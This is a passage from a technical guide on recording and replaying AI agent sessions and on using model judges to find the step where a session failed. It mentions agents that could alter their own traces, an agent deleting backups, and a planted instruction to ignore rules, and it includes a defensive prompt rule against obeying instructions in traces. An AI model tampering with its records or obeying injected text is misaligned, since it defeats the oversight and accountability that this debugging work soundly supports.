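A checkpoint would restore the deletion list and any other file that the agent changed but the recorder missed. It takes more work and storage, because the team has to copy the environment, or at least whatever changed since the last copy, and keep every copy it may want to return to. It can also restore only the systems the team controls, so it can't take back a payment or an email, or restore someone else's website. In one of Luan and colleagues' sessions, a request to Wikipedia succeeded the first time but failed with a "too many requests" error during the rerun.

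A team that saves checkpoints still needs to record calls, because the model usually runs on a provider's servers, which the team can't copy. It makes sense to record every call and save a checkpoint before each action that changes something the agent may use later. An agent that only reads and answers questions may need no checkpoints at all.

### Default settings often leave out the content

Many teams already have tracing switched on, but it may not record all of this. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Trace Replay*, traces from Dynamo, the company's software for running models on servers, omit prompts, responses and tool arguments unless the user separately enables them. The default trace records the time and length of each request and which blocks of the prompt also appeared in earlier requests. Replay then sends made-up text of about the same length to test how the servers handle the load.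 An investigator with a default Dynamo trace of the refund session could therefore see how long the customer's message was, but not what it said.

Cloudflare hosts agents on its network. Its Think framework and its wrapper for the AI SDK, a library for calling models, don't store messages or tool data unless the developer turns this on. Another framework, Flue, stores both by default. Even with storage on, Cloudflare may cut off long messages, reasoning and tool results, and it warns that its traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". A cut-off tool result can be worse for replay than a missing one, because the program may accept it and continue with incomplete data.

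A default setting can also store more than its name suggests. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder with four capture levels. The lowest is meant to keep only metadata, but the current release stores full prompts and responses at every level. The two lower levels keep some tool results only as digests, short fingerprints computed from the text. A digest can confirm that a result matches the original, but replay can't recover the result from it. A team on the default level could therefore have a record that is full of private conversations but can't be replayed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili documents all this openly. The practical advice is to inspect a stored session rather than rely on the name of a setting.

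### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for data such as the model, messages and tool calls, so one company's tools can read another's traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for most of what a boundary record needs, including separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded.

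In the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, the fields that hold content are optional. By default, a recorder that follows the conventions stores no instructions, messages or outputs, because these are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional, and OpenTelemetry advises against storing tool definitions by default because of their size. For production systems, it suggests storing the content separately and putting a reference in the trace, but it had not yet settled on a standard format for that reference. These fields describe individual calls, so a team still has to save the starting state and the environment.

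The conventions are not yet stable. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version and noted that field names could still change. In June, release 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to their own repository, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository still had no official release on August 21.

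For now, different recorders produce different data under the same label. OpenTelemetry asks existing recorders to keep using version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions until the user opts in to a newer one. Groves, an engineer at Datadog, describes teams that believe they are sending data in the 1.37 format when the data is in an older format or doesn't follow the conventions. A talk listed for Open Source Summit Europe (2026) also criticizes rival conventions for solving the same problems with incompatible names.

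A team that needs replay should keep its own complete record, in a format with a version number, and produce OpenTelemetry data from it for dashboards. The team should also keep a copy of the software that reads the record, because another version may reject it. For example, NovaFabric validators from version 0.104 or earlier reject records written by version 0.105.

### Redaction and retention

A complete record contains whatever customers and tools put into the session, including addresses, account numbers and passwords. Chronicle removes secrets before writing anything to storage, which avoids leaving an unredacted copy in a log or backup. NovaFabric redacts its files when the session ends, so unredacted text can stay on disk until then.

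Automatic redaction misses some sensitive data. NovaFabric's scanner looks for known patterns, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that it misses private keys, passwords, database connection strings, several kinds of access token and personal data in general. A separate tool can mask some of these, but the team has to switch it on.

Redaction can also remove evidence. One of Chawla and Koul's incidents involves a payout in which someone substituted a different account number. If the redactor replaces every account number with the same placeholder, the record no longer shows the substitution. Giving each distinct value its own placeholder throughout the session keeps the difference visible. A new request can then also be checked against the recorded one during replay, provided it is redacted in the same way.

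Even so, a model that receives placeholders is in a slightly different situation from the original session. For agents that handle money or delete data, it may be worth keeping an encrypted original that only a few investigators can open. Storing the content separately from the trace, as OpenTelemetry suggests, makes this easier because the team can give more people access to the trace than to the content.

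How long to keep the record depends on how long a failure can go unnoticed. Cloudflare keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid one. In the disk session, people may not notice that the backups are gone until they need to restore something, perhaps months later. A team that uses a service with short retention has to export its sessions before they expire.

An old record still allows reading and prefix replay, but a continuation needs the model, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 18 software-engineering papers that used OpenAI's models and published their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Missing materials explain much of that, so the result doesn't measure model change alone, but it is still a good reason to run continuations soon after an incident.

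### Keep the record where the agent cannot alter it

An agent that can write files may be able to change its own trace, and it could do so without any bad intention. For example, the disk-cleaning agent was looking for large folders that nobody had opened for three months, and a folder of old logs fits that description.

When NovaFabric launches an agent, the agent's program can write to the directory that holds the record, so NovaFabric treats that directory as untrusted once the program exits. If it finds links or special files there, it deletes them and marks the record as tampered with. In earlier versions, a link planted in the directory could make the secret scanner overwrite a file elsewhere on the machine. After this cleanup, NovaFabric stores a digest of every file. The digests are checked only if the user seals the record with a digital signature, which makes any later edit detectable.

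A seal can only show that the record hasn't changed since someone sealed it. If the agent rewrote an entry while the session was still running, the seal would protect the rewritten version. Recording from outside is safer for an agent that can run shell commands. One way is to route the agent's model and tool calls through a proxy, a separate program running under an account that the agent can't use. The proxy can send each record straight to write-once storage, where nobody can edit or delete it for a set period. NovaFabric supports both the proxy and write-once storage. A proxy records only the traffic that passes through it, so it will miss changes that the agent's program makes directly to a file.

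The team also has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. NovaFabric normally lets the agent continue and notes the gap in a file inside the record. That seems right for an agent that answers questions about opening hours. An agent that issues refunds should probably stop, because nobody will be able to investigate an unrecorded session. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes his own software and presents no new experiments, so his report is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well these defences work.

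### Checklist

Before an agent goes into use, run one ordinary session and check the stored record:

- Open a model call and compare it with what the program actually sent, including the instructions and tool definitions.
- Find the longest tool result and make sure that nothing has cut it off.
- Check that the record names the model requested, the model that responded, the settings sent and the version of the agent's code.
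- Make sure that the tracing service keeps every session and not just a sample.
- If agents or tools run in parallel, check that the record shows the order in which results arrived.
- List everything the tools read that isn't in their arguments, such as the date, and add it to the record.
- List the actions that change files, databases or outside services, and decide which need a checkpoint first.
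- Put a fake password and a fake home address into the session, then search the record for them.
- Try to edit and delete the record from the agent's own account. Both attempts should fail.
- Stop the recorder halfway through a session and see whether the agent carries on.
- Compare the retention period with the longest time a failure could go unnoticed.

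## Replay a session up to a chosen step

Suppose the company wants its support agent to decide again whether to pay the refund. The simplest way is to send the stored prompt for that decision to the model again. This yields other versions of that decision, but the session can't continue from there because the agent's program isn't running. The program keeps state, such as how many times it has gone through its loop and, with several agents, whose turn it is. Replay restores this state by running the program again from the start and giving it the recorded results.

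### The procedure

In the refund session, the decision to refund is the third of five recorded calls. SymTrace, the recorder that Luan and colleagues built, would replay the session up to that call as follows:

1. Start the agent's program with the original task, starting state and configuration. The program assembles its first prompt and calls the model.
2. Intercept the call before it reaches the model.
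3. Compare the call with the first record. Its position in the session and its content both have to match.
4. Return the recorded answer, which is a request to look up order 4417. The program continues as if the model had just answered.
5. Compare a digest of the rebuilt event with the digest of the original.
6. Treat the order lookup in the same way. The program receives "paid, $80, delivered", and the database gets no query.
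7. When the program makes its third call, send it to the model. This is the branch point, and every later call also runs live.

At the branch point, SymTrace can add a correction to the prompt. If the team adds nothing, the model simply decides again.

When a call doesn't match its record, Luan and colleagues' SymTrace stops and reports the first difference. It doesn't search later records for a match. For example, if someone has edited the agent's instructions since the incident, the first prompt will differ from the recorded one. If replay continued, the agent would reach the branch point with new instructions and a history of responses to the old ones.

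Some mismatches are harmless. Two requests can contain the same data with the fields in a different order, so SymTrace converts requests to a standard form before comparing them. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns against discarding too much in this conversion, since a different account number usually matters. If replay keeps stopping because the prompt contains today's date, it is better to give the program the recorded date than to ignore dates in the comparison, because the agent may have used the date to decide whether the customer was still entitled to a refund.

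### SymTrace's four conditions

Luan and colleagues say that the rebuilt prefix is faithful under four conditions. The record has to be complete, and the program between the calls has to behave the same way whenever it gets the same results. These two conditions already apply to the recording. The task, starting state, code and configuration also have to match the original session, and replay has to check every call and every rebuilt event as SymTrace does.

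Only the program has to be predictable, because the model and the tools don't run before the branch point. Reading the program's code may not reveal every source of variation, so a practical test is to replay a whole session many times, using recorded results throughout, and see whether the replay ever stops. Chawla and Koul did this 20 times with their six incidents and found no differences. Their agents were very simple, so a larger program could well fail the same test.

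SymTrace restores what the agents could see and what the program decided, but not network delays or clock time, which can affect a continuation. Suppose the program ends every session after ten minutes, and the original session took nine to reach the branch point. Replay gets there in seconds, so the continuation has almost ten minutes left instead of one and could finish work the original agent had no time for. The program should therefore count the recorded time as already used.

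Replay also leaves out changes made outside the program, such as the deletion list in the disk session. Luan and colleagues tested replay on all 536 of their failed sessions, whether or not the later steps depended on such changes. Some of their continuations may therefore have started with the environment in the wrong state.

### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

From the branch point on, the model runs live. Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, when they always pick the token with the highest score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

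The scores come from adding up many numbers. A computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, it got 102 different totals.

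When a language model generates an answer, the order in which the server adds numbers depends on how many users' requests it processes together. In a large batch, each processor core can add up the numbers for one request by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores with nothing to do, so the software divides each sum among several cores and combines the parts. The order is normally fixed for any given batch, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that it varies because the cores finish their work unpredictably.

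The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the support agent's decision can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

The differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The answers were identical for 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the answers keep diverging.

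This test used a single prompt and no tools, so it doesn't show how often an agent would change its actions. But if the support agent's scores for refunding and for asking a colleague are nearly equal, the same rounding could change whether it issues the refund.

### Serving systems that can repeat an answer

The solution is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also slows the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

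LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. SGLang's developers sent the same prompts 50 times in differently composed batches. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, but with deterministic mode on, each prompt produced the same output every time. The average slowdown was 34.35% in the two faster of the three configurations. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

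SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which fixes the random choices at temperatures above zero. This is probably more useful for replay than temperature zero, because a team can keep the temperature the agent used, generate twenty continuations, each with its own seed, and later reproduce any of them.

vLLM, another open-source serving program, has a similar setting, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes as a beta feature. It runs on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The developers list the models they have tested, from one with 300 million parameters up to DeepSeek-V3. The setting doesn't yet cover every model that runs across several chips.

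Such a setting is worth testing before use. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's initial version of one and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant on their machines. They didn't test the exact model for which the developers had claimed success, and the software has changed since. A simple check is to send one prompt 50 times while the server is idle and 50 times while it is busy, then count the different answers.

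Only the server's operator can switch these modes on. A team with its own hardware has a simpler option, which is to fix the seed and handle one request at a time. Shah found that a local model replays exactly under these conditions, though a different chip or software version may still change the result. A team whose agent uses a commercial provider will usually have to accept some variation and measure it.

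Repeatable output is useful for debugging, but it doesn't show how likely an outcome is. If the model gives the same continuation 50 times with the same seed, the team has still observed only one continuation.

### Tool calls after the branch point

*Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes two ways to run an agent again. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different outcome may come from the agent's choices or from changed data. In a controlled replay, the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or a fixed rule for answering tool calls. In the refund session, a live lookup would now show order 4417 as refunded. The agent might refuse a second refund for that reason alone, and the team could mistake this for better judgement.

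After the branch point, a tool result can come from four places:

| Source | Where it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded result | Reading data that the agent hasn't changed, with the same arguments as before | The result is out of date once the agent acts differently |
| Reset sandbox | Files, databases and services that the team can copy | The copy differs from the real system, or keeps changes from an earlier continuation |
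| Live tool | Reading data that rarely changes | Real payments and messages, changed data, or a service that refuses the request |
| Tool simulator | Tools that the team can't copy or safely call | The model invents a result that the real tool would never give |

Recorded results can mislead an agent that acts differently in the replay. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent makes its decision again, deletes only old log files and then lists the folders to check its work. If the team returns the recorded listing, it will still include the log files. The agent may conclude that the deletion failed and start deleting something else.

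A sandbox would show the correct listing, but the team has to reset it before each continuation. Otherwise the second continuation starts on a disk that the first has already cleaned.

In a replay, it is rarely acceptable to use the live version of a tool that changes something. Twenty continuations of the refund session could pay the customer another $1,600. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) discusses compensation steps, which cancel an earlier action with a later one. A company might be able to recover a payment this way, but it can't take back an email that someone has read. Mandl and colleagues conclude that an effect nobody can reverse or compensate for may need a control before it happens. The obvious control in a replay is to keep the real tool disconnected.

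A tool simulator is a language model that makes up the results of tool calls. It can answer almost any call, but its answers may not be realistic, so the team should mark every continuation that used a simulator.

The choice can differ between tools. For the support agent, it makes sense to take the original order lookup from the record and send refunds to a test version of the payment system.

### When the agent makes a call that nobody recorded

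Before the branch point, an unrecorded call is a mismatch, and replay stops. After it, new calls are normal because the agent may act differently. For example, it might request the customer's refund history, which it didn't do in the original session. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that a stored list of responses can't cover these new calls, so the experimenter needs an explicit rule for handling them.

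A reasonable rule is to try the sandbox first and use a simulator if the sandbox doesn't have the tool. If neither can answer, the team should end the continuation and record it as unresolved. Returning the closest recorded result is worse than stopping, because the agent could ask about order 4471 and receive the details of order 4417. Returning an error message also affects the result, because the agent may take it for an outage and hand a colleague a case it would have kept if the tool had worked.

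Unresolved continuations have to stay in the count. They are mostly the ones in which the agent did something new, so dropping them makes the original failure look more likely than it was. Suppose the agent decides again 20 times, pays the refund in eight continuations and asks for the unrecorded history in the other twelve. If the team drops those twelve, the agent seems to pay the refund every time, when the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

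### Chronicle's cut-point replay

SymTrace uses recorded results before a single branch point and live calls after it. Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's tool, lets a developer choose a recorded result or a live call at each step. The developer marks every model call, tool call and routing decision with a line of code, and Chronicle numbers calls that share a name, so three model calls become `agent[1]`, `agent[2]` and `agent[3]`. The test for the oversized share sale uses the recorded result of `agent[1]`, which contains the mistaken order, then runs the trading tool and `agent[2]` live with the new code.

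Chronicle matches calls less strictly than SymTrace. The third call to a tool receives the third recorded result, so a program that looked up the wrong order would still receive the result for the right one. Replay fails if the program makes more or fewer calls to a tool than before, but it doesn't detect a change in the sequence of calls if those numbers stay the same. Chawla and Koul say that a digest of the sequence would fix this with little overhead, but the version they tested doesn't have one.

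Some looseness is useful in a regression test, which checks that new code hasn't brought back an old fault. Developers often change the code and instructions, and a strict comparison of prompts would stop at every reworded sentence. Chronicle's tests accepted all 30 harmless rewordings that Chawla and Koul tried. An investigator who needs to know that the prefix is the original should use the stricter check.

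In all six incidents, the cut-point test failed the old tool and passed both the corrected tool and a harmless edit. A test that took every result from the record failed all three versions, since it never ran the tool. One cut-point run through the six incidents took 3.6 milliseconds, but that speed depends on using a script in place of the model. Half of the model calls ran live in these tests, and with a real model they would take time, cost money, and could give varying results. A team can avoid this by ending the test as soon as the tool has accepted or blocked the action.

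If a developer forgets to mark an unpredictable call in Chronicle, the call runs live without warning. Chronicle also can't record parallel tool calls, and it doesn't yet reproduce a recorded error when it replays a call.

### How often the original failure came back

Luan and colleagues reran each of their 536 failed sessions in full three times and replayed each one three times. The replays switched from the recording to live execution at the step that the human annotators had labelled as the failure.

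| | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, share of all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts, share of sessions | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Across 1,608 replays, all 6,159 rebuilt prefix events matched the originals, so the missing 19% must come from what happened after the branch point or from how Luan and colleagues measured it.

Most replays also held few events fixed. In the 381 sessions with only two or three events before the labelled step, replay improved on full reruns by 9.80 percentage points per attempt. The gain was 17.76 points with four to eight events and 25.69 with nine or more. Luan and colleagues conclude that replay is particularly suitable for long tasks. This seems likely, although the group with nine or more events had only 48 sessions, judging from their percentages. Sessions that go wrong late may also differ in other ways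 from those that go wrong early.

After the branch point, the model can fail in a new way. In one web task, three replays with identical prefixes produced three different answers, none supported by evidence. Luan and colleagues counted a failure as a reproduction of the original only if it worked in the same way, occurred at an equivalent point in the session, and had evidence in the trace. Belonging to the same broad category was not enough. Outside services also changed, as when Wikipedia refused a request that it had originally answered.

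A language model judged whether two failures were the same. In a check of 72 of its verdicts, 64 were right, five were wrong and three were unclear. In all five wrong verdicts, the model missed a recurrence, so the true recurrence rates are probably slightly higher.

Part of the shortfall would occur even if replay worked perfectly. If the agent could have decided differently at the labelled step, some continuations should avoid the failure, and a team replays the refund session from step 2 to find out whether they do. Because the recurrence rate mostly reflects the agent and its surroundings, the digests are the better check on whether the replay worked.

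If every session had the same 80.78% chance of failing again on each replay, all three replays would fail in 0.8078³, or 52.7%, of sessions, which is almost the same as the measured figure in the table. This suggests that the failure is about equally likely to recur in most sessions, rather than always recurring in some and never in others. So a team whose first replay doesn't reproduce the failure should try several more before it doubts the recording. For full reruns, the same calculation gives 31.4%, well below the measured 41.42%, so some tasks must fail in the same way much more reliably than others.

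### How to report an action-match rate

Shah reports an action-match rate instead of claiming that a replay is reproducible. A team can calculate one by giving the model the same recorded prefix *K* times and counting how often it repeats the original action:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\phi\big(a_k^{(j)}\big) = \phi\big(a_k\big)\right]$$

Here *a*ₖ is the recorded action at step *k*, and *a*ₖ^(j) is the action from the *j*th attempt. The function φ picks out the part of the action that has to match. Suppose the support agent attempts the step 20 times, calls the refund tool in 18 attempts and asks for $80 in 15 of those calls. The match rate is 90% for the tool name and 75% for the name and amount together. With only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% rate is about 70% to 97%.

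*Replayable Financial Agents* compares whole sessions by their final decision, the set of tools used, their order, their arguments and their results. It applies the first three comparisons to 2,957 recorded runs of two invented tasks (checking transaction alerts and repairing faulty financial data). On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but called the tools in the same order for only 26%. On the alerts task, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B was instead more consistent in its tool order, which was the same for 92% of cases, than in its decision, which was the same for 86%.

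In one data case, a trade had a negative price. All three of Sonnet's runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that escalates a problem to a person. Anyone comparing only the final decisions would have missed this difference. The runs may not even have agreed on the decision, because the program entered "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output, and the logs don't record when it did so.

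These percentages also count a case only if all its runs agree, so they fall as the number of runs rises. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer otherwise, three runs all agree about 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree about 43% of the time. The hosted models in this study had three runs per case and the local ones had eight, so the two groups' figures aren't comparable. The action-match rate avoids this problem because it compares each attempt separately with the original.

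Mandl and colleagues suggest comparing only the properties that later steps use. For the refund, these are whether the agent pays, how much and to whom. A differently worded explanation to the customer doesn't matter unless the team is investigating the wording.

A replay report should give the number of attempts, what counted as a match, the model and its settings, the date, and where the tool results came from. It also helps to measure the match rate on a few ordinary sessions when the agent goes into use and again after an incident. If the agent repeats its original action only once in 20 attempts, the choice may have been rare, or the provider may have changed the model. A changed model is more likely if the match rate has also dropped on the ordinary sessions.

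## Find candidate steps by reading the trace

The cheapest way to shortlist steps to re-run from is to give a language model the trace and ask where the session went wrong. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. In 2025, judges named the right step only slightly more often than chance. They are now much better on short traces but still usually fail on long ones.

### Three ways to ask a judge

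Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures on their Who&When dataset:

- All at once: the judge gets the task and the whole trace, and names the agent and the step in one answer.
- Step by step: the judge gets the trace one step at a time and decides whether the latest step contains a mistake. The procedure stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the judge gets the whole trace and decides which half contains the mistake. It then gets only that half and chooses again, until one step is left.

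An all-at-once judge gives a single verdict, so its errors can't accumulate. But it has to find one decision in a long text where the damage is easier to see than the mistake. In the disk session, any judge will detect that the agent deletes the backups at step 7. To detect the mistake in the plan at step 2, a judge has to compare the plan with the rule about backups and find that it makes no exception for them.

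Binary search needs several correct verdicts in a row. A trace of 64 steps takes six, because halving 64 six times leaves one step. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole search succeeds about half the time:

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

If the judge picks the wrong half once, the mistake is no longer in the text given to the judge, so later verdicts can't recover it. To succeed in 90% of searches, the judge would have to get each verdict right about 98.3% of the time. The first verdict may well be the hardest. In the disk session, the bad plan is in the first half, but the ignored warning and the deletion are both in the second.

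A team could ask each question three times and take the majority answer. If the answers were independent, this would raise the accuracy of each verdict from 90% to 97.2%, and the accuracy of the search over 64 steps to 84%. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it rereads the same text, so the real gain would be smaller.

The main danger for a step-by-step judge is a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, and the real mistake is at step 40. It has to pass 39 correct steps before it gets there:

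$$0.95^{39} \approx 0.135$$

The judge therefore stops too early in 86.5% of such traces. To reach step 40 nine times out of ten, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.3%, and it would then still have to recognise the mistake. It also judges each step without seeing the later ones, so if the agent mistypes a command and corrects it one step later, the judge may stop at the typo.

Most of this problem comes from the stopping rule. If the judge instead marks every step that looks wrong, a 5% false-alarm rate in a 64-step trace produces about three false candidates, plus the real one if the judge spots it. The marks alone don't show which candidate is the real error, but there are few enough to test each one.

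### The Who&When scores from 2025

Who&When's 184 failures come from 127 systems. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. They ran each procedure on both parts of the dataset, the generated teams and Magentic-One, with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt. The table averages the four results for each procedure. The token counts are for the Magentic-One traces, which are longer.

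| Procedure | Right agent | Right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

People usually quote accuracies of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The paper's abstract credits both to "the best method", but they come from different procedures. The 14.2% is less than three percentage points above random guessing, and the all-at-once judge did worse than guessing. Random guessing does fairly well here because the traces from the generated teams are short.

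All three procedures scored close to zero on Magentic-One traces of 93 to 130 steps. Many of the wrong answers were close to the labelled step, though. Across all Magentic-One traces, the all-at-once judge named a step within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step judge.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the procedures by having the all-at-once judge choose the agent and the step-by-step judge then check only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One traces from 7.90% to 12.28%, but used 149,177 tokens.

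The verdicts were more useful when taken together. All three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One. A team with many failures could combine an unreliable judge's verdicts to decide which agent to work on first.

These scores are now out of date, although some papers still present them as current. Huo and colleagues (2026), for example, cite Who&When for the claim that "even frontier models" locate the failing step very poorly. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the three procedures on all 184 traces with newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). Step accuracy was 15% to 18% for all at once, 22% to 27% for step by step, and 32% to 38% for binary search. Binary search probably benefits from the many short traces, since a search over ten steps needs only three or four verdicts.

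### What to put in the prompt

Better prompts helped even the old model, GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the trace and added a short reminder of the guidance that the human annotators had followed. With the all-at-once procedure and the correct answers supplied, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One traces rose from 6% to 24%. They report only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

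Both are likely to matter. Without step numbers, a judge that has found the mistake still has to count messages to report where it is, so some near misses may be counting errors. In Deng and colleagues' tests with GLM-5.2, the all-at-once judge named the exact step in 17.9% of traces, but came within one step in 46.7%. A judge may also misjudge which message contains the mistake and pick one next to it, so the team should check the steps just before and after any step it names.

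The judge needs this guidance because without a definition it will use its own, and may look for the first breach when the label marks the decisive error. But a better prompt can't fix a doubtful label. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 GAIA traces whose labels Ma and colleagues considered certain, and in 7% of the 14 whose labels they considered uncertain.

A prompt for a company's own traces could contain:

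- The task, the agent's instructions and any other rules in force.
- What went wrong in the end, and what should have happened instead.
- Every step, with its number.
- The chosen definition of the first wrong step, with an example.
- A request to explain how the mistake led to the failure before naming the step.
- Room for up to three candidates, and for the answer that no single step was responsible.
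- A warning that the trace is evidence, and that the judge must not follow instructions inside it.

The last item is there because the judge reads everything the agent read, including, in the refund session, the instruction to ignore the rules.

Not all of these items have been tested. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for reasoning improved every score they measured. Supplying the correct answer raised the step-by-step judge's score from 15.3% to 25.5% on the short traces, but made no clear difference on the long ones.

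### Follow the mistake through the trace

A judge that looks at each step separately tends to choose a step after the first mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "downstream contamination". In one example, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the following steps on failed attempts to recover, which look worse than the click itself.

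Several methods therefore work out which steps depend on which. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, describe a search with these stages:

1. A model writes down what a correct solution would involve. It sees the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agent's own reasoning can't mislead it.
2. FALAT divides the trace into short windows and summarises each one. It compares the summaries and the original text with the expected solution, and marks suspicious steps.
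3. For each pair of suspicious steps, it labels how the earlier one affected the later one. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. FALAT then drops steps whose effects never reached the final answer.
4. It takes the three strongest candidates and asks whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer. It selects the earliest that passes.
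5. It compares the selected step with its neighbours, up to two steps away on each side, and collects arguments for and against each.

In the disk session, the deletion list at step 4 builds on the plan at step 2, so the blame should move back to the plan. A typing error that the agent corrected immediately would drop out at stage 3. The question at stage 4 nearly matches the definition of a decisive error, but a model answers it by imagining the corrected session without running it.

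Rafi and colleagues ran FALAT with GPT-5.4-Mini and removed parts of it in turn. On the short traces, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 31.7% without the summaries and to 37.3% without the labels. On the long traces, removing the expected solution barely changed accuracy (22.2% with it and 22.4% without).

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, first links steps across the whole trace, then looks for suspicious ones. Some links follow from how the agent framework works, such as the link between a tool request and its result. Others depend on content, such as the link between a search and a later calculation that uses a number from it. DeFA then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and a judge given these links makes the final choice.

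One Who&When task asks how many films appear in two rankings. DeFA links three of the steps, 12 → 16 → 19:

- At step 12, the browsing agent retrieves a table of films.
- At step 16, another agent uses the table to compare the two rankings.
- At step 19, the system outputs the answer, which is five. The correct answer is six.

The table at step 12 correctly has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, the agent leaves out *Demon Slayer* and counts *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten. Step 19 only repeats the result. DeFA therefore chooses step 16, which matches the human label. A judge that saw only the final answer and the table might have blamed the search.

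The links seem to help mainly with the final choice. With GLM-5.2, DeFA's candidates included the labelled step in 83.2% of traces, and the judge picked it in 52.7%. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates but hid the links between them, the judge picked the labelled step in only 40.2%. DeFA uses about nine model calls per trace, while an all-at-once judge uses one.

### Check every step against generated rules

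AgentRx leaves less for the judge to work out. As Huo and colleagues describe it, a language model first writes constraints that a correct session should satisfy. AgentRx then checks every step against every constraint and gives the judge the results, listed by step number.

For the disk session, the constraints might include "do not list a backup folder for deletion" and "stop if the rehearsal gives a warning". These would flag steps 4 and 6. They would miss the plan at step 2 unless the model had also written a constraint about plans, so the method depends heavily on which constraints the model writes.

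In Deng and colleagues' tests, AgentRx found the labelled step in 36% to 40% of the Who&When traces. It beat binary search by seven percentage points with GLM-5.2, but by only one or two with the other models. Its list of violations is still useful for an accountability review.

### Train a model to find the step

AgenTracer is a model with eight billion parameters, trained for failure attribution. Deng and colleagues report that its developers created training examples by changing steps in recorded sessions and rerunning them, and by inserting faults into sessions. Inserted faults need no human labels because the developers know which step they broke, but artificial faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Rafi and colleagues quote AgenTracer's step accuracy on Who&When as 37.3% for short traces and 20.7% for long ones.

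Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues train their method, SOAP, on failed traces in which nobody has labelled the wrong step. SOAP passes each step through an open model and records the model's internal activations as a list of numbers. Most steps in a failed session are still ordinary, so the common patterns in these numbers mainly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects some of these patterns and gives a high error score to steps that fit them poorly.

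To deal with downstream contamination, SOAP then passes part of the blame back. It uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier step when it reads a later one:

$$\tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i$$

Here *S*(*s*ᵢ) is the error score of step *i* on its own. *B*ᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each depends on step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The wrong click at step 12 might look harmless by itself, but the high scores of the failed recovery attempts that depend on it raise its score.

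SOAP still needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the traces to choose γ, the patterns and which layer of the model to read. For Magentic-One, a fifth is only about twelve traces, so the settings may not suit another system.

### Read more than the judge's answer

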